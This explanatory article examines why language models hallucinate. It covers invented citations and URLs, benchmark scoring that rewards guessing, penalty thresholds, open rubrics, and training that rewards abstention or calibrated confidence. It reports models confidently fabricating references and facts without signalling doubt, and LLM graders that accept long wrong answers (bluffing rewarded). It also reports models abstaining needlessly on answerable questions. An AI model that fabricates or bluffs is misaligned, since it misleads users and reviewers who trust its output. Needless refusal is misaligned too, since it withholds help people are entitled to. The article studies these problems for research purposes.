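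For several years, Li has informally tested models by asking them about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o made a similar error, recognizing the contest but inventing the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from 2023. Recognizing a contest takes much less memory than storing its challenges, so a model is likely to be able to do the first long before the second. In between, it is especially likely to answer wrongly.

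### How often models invent references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for references in four fields, then looked up the references in three databases. The share classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little too high, because 8 of 75 supposedly invented references turned out to be real when Naser checked them using a model with web search. *GhostCite* (2026) used a different method and found rates from 14% to 95% among 13 models.

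Some of Naser's results fit the capacity explanation. GPT-5-mini invented about half as large a share of its references as the smaller GPT-5-nano, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did better than the smaller Llama 4 Scout. All ten models did worse on recent works than on foundational ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Foundational works appear more often in training data, and some recent ones would not have appeared at all. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders.

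But size can't be the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, at 48.8%. The two GPT-5 models gave only about half as many references as most of the others, so they may have done well partly by leaving out doubtful ones. Whether the prompt asks for references also matters. When Naser asked about the same subjects without requesting references, the ten models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers.

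Agreement between models helps show whether a reference is real. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, probably because models that have stored an article will give the same title, while invented titles tend to differ. The check is weaker for closely related models, which Li found often give the same wrong answers about rare facts.

People who use these models miss many invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and looked for ones that matched no known work. They couldn't tell whether an unmatched reference was a model's invention or an ordinary mistake, so they measured the increase in unmatched references since chatbots became common. They estimate that papers in four large collections added 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August 2025,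 these made up 1.9% of references on SSRN, a site for social science and law preprints, and 0.2 to 0.4% in the other three collections.

Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. When invented references named real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more than those named in comparable genuine references. The familiar-name mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would simple guessing, since prolific authors are more likely to have written any given paper.

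### Why search helps but doesn't settle every case

Kalai and Vempala recommend letting a model look up facts in a database when it writes, and they note that the database could help even if it were built entirely from the training data. It could supply a reference that appeared several times in that data but that the model failed to store. Guo and Li's theory also supports the idea, because a model that can look facts up no longer has to fit them into its parameters.

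Results with commercial search tools have been weaker. *GhostCite* found that online search had no consistent effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. All three could search the web. They got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

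The test asked the model to complete references to real papers. Some of the other 49.1% had only an isolated mistake, such as a wrong page number, and a reader could still find the paper. In others, the model had substituted another work, so the author, title and venue were all wrong and the reference would send a reader to the wrong work.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models still relied heavily on memory even when they could search. Another reason is probably that the search tools had more trouble finding the newest papers. GPT-5 got 59.7% of details right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, although both sets appeared after its training data ended.

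Rao and Callison-Burch got better results with a more rigid procedure. They had the models write a reference, then gave them the official record from a bibliographic database and asked them to revise the reference. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3% and made 0.8% of the details worse, compared with 4.8% when a model searched and revised in a single step.

Web addresses cause similar trouble. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten search-equipped systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these addresses had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a long report, had the worst rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's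 equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports don't have to be this unreliable. The researchers suggest that some systems may combine parts of real addresses into new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking addresses, and fewer than 1% of the addresses in the models' final answers were dead. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the same tool because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Even when an address works, the page may not support the claim beside it, so a reader still has to open the page to check.

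These remedies work only if somebody has recorded the fact. A lawyer's software can check a cited case against a court database and delete the citation if there is no match. When a model's search finds nothing, as with an unlisted birthday, the model may still guess if its developers' scoring rewards guessing.

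## Quiz questions: when the scoring makes guessing the best strategy

On a quiz that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or a blank, a guess can only help. Other quizzes take points off for mistakes, and the size of that penalty determines how sure a test-taker should be before answering.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a chance q of being right, its average score is

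$$q - L(1-q)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table shows the correctness threshold, t, for several penalties, along with the average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and for a blind guess at a birthday.

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Answer with a 60% chance | Guess at an unknown birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
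| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −8.97 |

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. For an unknown birthday, a penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong guess makes the expected scores equal, and a larger penalty makes abstaining better.

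A misprint in OpenAI's preprint pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The right penalty is 3, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.

An examiner can get the same behavior by giving partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives back the original scheme, so the best choice on every question is the same. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a test-taker does best by answering only when more than 75% sure.

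### Chow's reject option

The idea is older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for pattern recognition systems that can "reject" an item, or decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the model in which both errors and rejections are penalized. In the modern form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, and the system should reject an item if its most likely label has a probability of 1 − c or less. On a quiz that gives t points for abstaining, an abstention scores 1 − t less than a right answer, so c = 1 − t and Chow's rule gives the threshold t again.

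Chow's rule assumes the system's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it with confidence scores estimated from data. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 80%. With a penalty of 3, it will answer those questions because 80% is above the threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of item, which worked better on satellite and aerial images. A language model might similarly need a stricter threshold for birthdays than for capital cities.

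### When a guess helps the person asking

The same rule applies outside quizzes if L is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. A score of zero then represents what happens after the model says "I don't know", which is usually that the user looks elsewhere.

Say someone wants the title of a half-remembered song, and the model has a guess with a 30% chance of being right. The right title would save ten minutes of searching, while a wrong one would waste half a minute of listening. L is therefore 0.05 and the threshold is just under 5%, so the guess saves the user more than two and a half minutes on average.

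Now suppose movers ask how much weight an elevator can carry. A right answer saves them a ten-minute phone call, but a wrong one could injure somebody. If we count that harm as 10,000 lost minutes, L is 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%. A model that is 95% sure should still tell them to make the call.

These numbers are invented, and neither the model nor its developer knows the real values exactly. Kalai and colleagues also point out that overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study. So L depends on the kind of error as well as the question.

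A guess at a stranger's birthday almost never passes this test, because the right date would have to help the user at least 364 times as much as a wrong date would harm them. That is possible mainly when the user can immediately tell that a date is wrong.

### Two models on the same quiz

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, many about obscure people and events. OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA shows how much the penalty for wrong answers matters. The table gives the published results for GPT-5-mini (which OpenAI lists as gpt-5-thinking-mini) and the older o4-mini, and the resulting average score per question at three penalties.

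| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with L = 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score with L = 0.041 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Score with L = 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. In every hundred questions, it answered 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher once each wrong answer loses more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.041. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good.

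When Kalai and colleagues ran the two models again, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. With these figures, the models' ranking flips at a penalty of about 0.08 points per wrong answer. The exact number is unreliable because it changed between runs, but it is very low in both.

They also told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions then fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead had come from its willingness to guess. The extra answers raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, so about 9% of them were right. That is far better than a blind guess at a birthday, but those answers would still lower the score if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.1 points.

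### Ten benchmarks

If most tests penalized errors, a model like o4-mini would score poorly and its developer would have a reason to fix it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to find out how common such penalties are.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | Partial on WildBench, none on the rest |
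| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (level 5), MuSR | None |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but it may also encourage guessing. "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, the range for replies that don't help the user in a meaningful way, while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

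Using language models as graders can also reward bluffing, because they sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Some tests do give credit for caution. The full HELM collection includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but that test isn't part of the main leaderboard. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a measure of hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

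The survey covers only ten hand-picked benchmarks, but the big developers quote them when they release a model. The survey is weaker evidence that scoring explains why chatbots invent birthdays, because most of the ten test reasoning, programming or following instructions, and few of their questions are about arbitrary facts. A habit of guessing learned on mathematics problems would have to carry over to questions about people. GPT-5-mini also abstained on more than half of SimpleQA even though accuracy was the usual headline score, so developers can evidently resist the incentive to encourage guessing.

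### Alexander's case for "guesses"

Students face the same incentive. In a March 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander objects that the word "hallucinations" makes AI seem crazy, or at least prone to failures that no person could understand. He thinks "shameless guesses" is more accurate, because most people have made them at school.

Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions but never on short-answer ones, even though a guess there would also have had a positive expected score. He could have written "John Smith" whenever a history test asked for a name he didn't know. He estimates that each guess would have had a one in 10,000 chance of being right, and that the habit might have earned him about one extra point in his whole school career. He didn't do it because it would have been embarrassing. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, so it keeps guessing until its developers train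 it to stop.

In the threshold rule, shame acts as an unwritten penalty for wrong answers. It can be small, since any penalty above 1/9,999 of a point makes "John Smith" a bad answer.

The essay is less accurate about where the guessing comes from. Alexander writes that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, which is true of a quiz with L = 0 and of post-training that works like one. But in pretraining, confidence in a wrong word raises the loss, so the model learns to spread its probability over many surnames.

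Alexander first wanted to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations". He cites research in which models activated features related to deception while hallucinating, and concludes that the AI knows its answer is probably wrong. If that were generally true, models would only need a reason to abstain, and a stated penalty for wrong answers should stop the guessing. The experiment below shows that a stated penalty reduces guessing but falls far short of stopping it.

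"Guess" describes an invented birthday well, but not a misconception that a model repeats with high confidence. The word also doesn't convey that the model gave no warning that it was guessing. Calling the guess "shameless" partly conveys this.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Many exams for people have used penalties for wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a five-choice question worth one point, a quarter-point penalty makes the average score from a blind guess zero. Students can read about the penalty in the instructions and adjust how much they guess.

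Researchers had penalized language models for errors before, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, which leaves the rules unstated, developers can't agree on how cautious a model should be, and a model tuned for one penalty will lose to another model at a different penalty. With an open rubric, a single model can in principle be the best at every penalty, by guessing freely when errors aren't penalized and abstaining more as the penalty rises.

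They also want to change existing benchmarks instead of adding new ones. Tests for hallucination already exist, but they have attracted much less attention than the main leaderboards.

To see how this would affect developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple three-step method of reducing hallucinations on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with default settings in February 2026.

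1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

This consistency check should work well on arbitrary facts. Two random guesses at a birthday match only once in 365 times, so the check would remove nearly all such guesses. It works less well if the model tends to repeat one wrong answer. A model that answers "1 January" 80% of the time will pass the check with that date 64% of the time.

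The table gives the average score per question before and after adding the check.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
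| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The closed rubric with L = 0 is plain accuracy, and all four models scored lower on it with the check, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. But it clearly reduced errors. Each model's error rate is the difference between the first two columns. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from 28% to 9%, while its accuracy fell by 10 points. The check raises Gemini's score at any penalty above about 0.53, and the break-even penalty is lower for the other three models.

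With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, from 0 to 9. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for L = 0 Kalai and colleagues used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains at L = 0 come from having a second try. At L = 1, the check also raised every score under the closed rubric, so the penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile.

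Even without the check, all four models scored higher at L = 1 when the question stated the scoring rules, including the penalty. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. When there was no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from being told so, because it had been abstaining on about a third of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the question included an instruction to answer only above that level of confidence. The weakness of Chow's rule applies here too, since a model that overestimates its chance of being right will guess too often however clearly the question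 states the penalty.

### Objections to open rubrics

People who use chatbots rarely say how bad a mistake would be for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage of closed rubrics, which are closer to real use. It is a serious problem for open rubrics, because a model could learn to abstain only when a question mentions penalties. That model would do well on open-rubric tests and still invent birthdays for users who don't mention penalties.

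A company can reduce the problem by stating the stakes on its users' behalf. OpenAI's preprint suggests putting the confidence target in the system message, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. A hospital could set a high target for the model its staff use, and a quiz app could set none. *I-CALM* (2026) studies prompts of this kind, which state payoffs and encourage truthfulness without changing the model. But no single target suits a general chatbot, because the same person may ask it about song titles and elevators. Developers would still need closed-rubric tests in which the penalty depends on the question, and Kalai and colleagues concede that different harms are hard to assess.

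The scoring also treats uncertainty as all or nothing. "Probably in the autumn" is more useful than "I don't know" and safer than "30 September", but a grader has to mark it right, wrong or unanswered. A date one day out loses as many points as one six months out. OpenAI's preprint calls the scheme a "false trichotomy" and defends it as better than the false dichotomy of right and wrong. That is a fair argument for replacing plain accuracy with open rubrics, but a model trained only to answer or abstain would have no reason to learn to hedge.

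### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also put the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

*TruthRL* (2025) compared a right-or-wrong reward with one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstentions to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved a meaningful number. The difference arises because GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of replies to the same question and favors those that score above the group's average. If one reply abstains and another is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward scores them equally,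 so the model doesn't learn to prefer either, while the three-level reward favors the abstention.

The same mechanism can make a model abstain too often. Early in training, a model gets few hard questions right, so many groups contain only errors and abstentions. *KARL* (2026) reports that abstaining scores above the average in all of these groups, so the model can fall into an "abstention trap" before it has learned to answer. It then stops improving and may get worse.

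*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, tries to avoid this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. The reward is roughly 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success. If that chance is 80%, abstaining earns 0.2 and trying earns 0.8 on average, which encourages the model to try. The reward for abstaining is also lowered if the model starts abstaining too much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

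This kind of reward usually builds one level of caution into the model, so a developer who wants a different level has to retrain it.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer together with a number for how confident it is. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the stated confidence, the reward is

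$$R = y - (r - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

One might worry that a model could avoid the squared term by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. To see why this doesn't pay, let q be the true chance that the answer is right. The average reward works out as

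$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q^2 - (r - q)^2$$

This is highest when r equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then q², which is larger for better answers, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for other scoring rules too, as long as they are bounded. The logarithmic score is unbounded, and it can reward a wrong answer more than one that may be right: an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, on average, while an answer sure to be wrong earns 0 if the model states 0% confidence.

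Under the Brier reward, the best reply to a question about an unknown birthday is a date with a stated confidence of 1/365. The model would still guess, but the user would see from the low confidence that the date is a guess.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions could not be answered reliably. Ordinary training produced an accuracy of 63.0% and an average gap of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy, as one would expect from a model that reported near-certainty in every answer. Their method produced almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, but a gap of only 0.03. On six other sets of questions, their method's gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training, so the improvement only partly carried over.

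Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) connect this reward to the threshold rule in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a quiz gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which again makes t the threshold. A model with stated confidence r answers whenever t is at most r and abstains otherwise. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its average score is 2r − r² if its answer is right and −r² if it is wrong. This is exactly the Brier reward above, so stating a confidence under that reward amounts to fixing in advance whether the model answers at each threshold.

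Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards of this type. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This supports OpenAI's point that a small model's confidence can reflect the limits of its knowledge.

### One model for every penalty

Wu and colleagues had first tried something closer to an open rubric. They put a random threshold in each training question and based the model's reward on the matching penalty. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when errors carried no penalty. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many levels of caution at once.

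*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler cause. GRPO divides each reply's advantage over the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If six of eight replies are wrong and two abstain, the abstentions beat the average by 0.75L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The spread is 0.43L, so the abstentions' advantage after the division is 1.73 whether L is 0.1 or 9. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the division removed almost all the information about the size of the penalty.

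He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the spread. The largest penalties then dominated training and made it unstable, so the researchers gradually shrank all the rewards for questions with high thresholds. This doesn't change whether answering is the best choice, because every reward for a question is multiplied by the same positive number.

When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting four-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49% across eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics problems, as the threshold went up, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones.

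The model did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, it knew fewer than 5% of the answers and fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points. Its average score over all the thresholds was negative, as was that of a 30-billion-parameter model trained the same way. Both would have scored higher by never answering. The training questions may be partly responsible, since they came from mathematics and HotpotQA and gave the models little practice at recognizing which obscure facts they had not stored.

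## Answering every question or never being wrong: what models give up

A model that never answers is never wrong. OpenAI's preprint describes a more useful program that also makes no errors, as long as its fixed list of answers is correct. The program uses a calculator to add 3 and 8 and the list to give the chemical symbol for gold, and it abstains on any question that neither covers.

The program's calculator handles systematic facts, including sums nobody has written down before, and its list handles arbitrary facts that somebody has looked up and entered. On an unlisted birthday, the program does as well as any model could. But it can't suggest a title for a half-remembered song, summarize a letter, or answer any other question that isn't on its list. A developer can therefore avoid errors, but has to decide how many useful answers to give up to do so.

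### A hundred questions

Suppose a well-calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 95% on 40 of them, 60% on another 30 and 5% on the last 30. A question in the last group might be about the year a minor official took office, which the model can narrow down to about twenty possibilities. The table shows the average results of four policies.

| | Answer all 100 | Answer the first 70 | Answer the first 40 | Answer none |
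|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57.5 | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| Wrong | 42.5 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 42.5% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| Errors as a share of answers given | 42.5% | 20% | 5% | – |

As the model abstains on more questions, it gives up more right answers for each error it avoids. Abstaining on the last 30 questions avoids 28.5 errors and loses only 1.5 right answers. Abstaining on the middle 30 as well avoids another 12 errors but loses 18 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The model can't tell which two of its 40 confident answers are wrong, so it can avoid those last two errors only by giving up the 38 right answers too.

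### Two hallucination rates

"Hallucination rate" can refer to more than one row of this table. Kalai and colleagues divide the number of errors by the total number of questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, divides the number of errors by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. For the model that answers the first 70 questions, the rate is 14% by the first definition and 32% by the second.

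The first definition measures how often a model answers a question falsely. The second counts only the questions the model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a false answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets one wrong has a rate of 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

The second rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model that answers 70 questions learns the answers to 20 of the 30 it used to skip. It now gets 76 right and 14 wrong, and abstains on 10. It makes the same number of errors, but its rate on the second definition rises from 32% to 58% because it abstains on fewer questions.

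A model that never answers scores zero on both rates, so neither rate means much without the model's accuracy. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. Artificial Analysis put it at 51% that month. Readers can't compare these rates without knowing the questions and the denominator used for each.

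### The AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind Artificial Analysis's figures. The original version of the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

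The models have no search or other tools. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. This makes the rubric partly open, since the instructions indicate that errors count against the models but not by how much.

A second language model then sorts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty without giving a value counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the number of answers in each group, the two main measures are

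$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues call this threshold arguably better than the usual threshold of zero, but not right for every situation.

A model that never answers has a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025, when the best score was 4.8. Models have improved greatly since then. The best score was 54 on the revised question set of October 2026, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy and removed those it had made public.

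The table gives results for four models on the revised questions, mostly from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The wrong answers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's rate are calculated from the published figures, so they are approximate. The last column shows what the same answers would score if each error subtracted nine points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with L = 9 |
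|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 29 |

Which model scores highest depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 scores highest when the penalty is below about 0.6 points, Gemini 4 Carbon when it is between about 0.6 and 4 points, and Gemini 4 Argon when it is higher. With a penalty of nine points, both Claude models would have scored higher by answering no questions, though they might have answered fewer if their instructions had stated that penalty.

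In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the revised questions had been 50%. The increase doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra makes more errors, because the rate can rise when a model learns more. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2.

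The firm also includes the test in its main ranking of models, where accuracy makes up 10% of the total and "non-hallucination" 5%. A developer can now gain a little on a prominent leaderboard by making a model abstain, which is the kind of change Kalai and colleagues asked for. But if non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model can lose points by learning more answers. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it used to skip. Its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to its total, but its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11. Its total would fall slightly even though it made no new errors. The net score doesn't have this problem.

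### Do low rates cost right answers?

Comparing Google's models suggests that reducing hallucinations can mean giving up correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the older questions. But it answered 50% of them correctly, five points fewer than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 51%. Their net scores were almost the same, 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra.

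The following month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon was ten points more accurate than Argon on the revised questions, and that its rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. In every hundred questions, Carbon got ten more right and only two or three more wrong. Few people would prefer Argon unless errors were very harmful.

These comparisons don't separate caution from knowledge, because a model can get fewer questions right either by knowing less or by declining to answer more often. A better test changes how cautious a model is without changing what it knows. Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA with a consistency check, which makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree. Their scores imply the following changes per hundred questions.

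| Model | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |

Caution led to fewer right answers, but all four models avoided more errors than they lost right answers. The number of right answers lost for each error avoided also depends on how well a method picks out the doubtful answers. Discarding GPT-5's answers at random would lose about one right answer for every error avoided, because GPT-5 was right and wrong almost equally often.

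The trade-off applies to a model with fixed knowledge, so a later model that has learned more can be both more accurate and less prone to guess. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that accuracy rose by eight points between the two models while the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. Combined with the firm's net score of 42 for GPT-6.1 Sol, these figures imply about seven fewer errors per hundred questions.

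### Needless abstention

A model abstains needlessly when its answer would have been worth giving. Whether an answer is worth giving depends on how likely it is to be right, which developers can estimate by telling the model to guess.

When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 that errors on SimpleQA carried no penalty, it got more questions right. The gain implies that roughly a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been correct, compared with about 9% for GPT-5-mini. A one-in-four chance of being right is too low for a question about an elevator's weight limit, but abstaining is a real loss when the user wants a song title and can check it in half a minute.

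How much a user loses when the model abstains also depends on what happens next. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate could work well with search tools, because it would use them when it didn't know an answer. The user would then wait a few more seconds, but a user with nowhere else to look loses whatever value the guess had.

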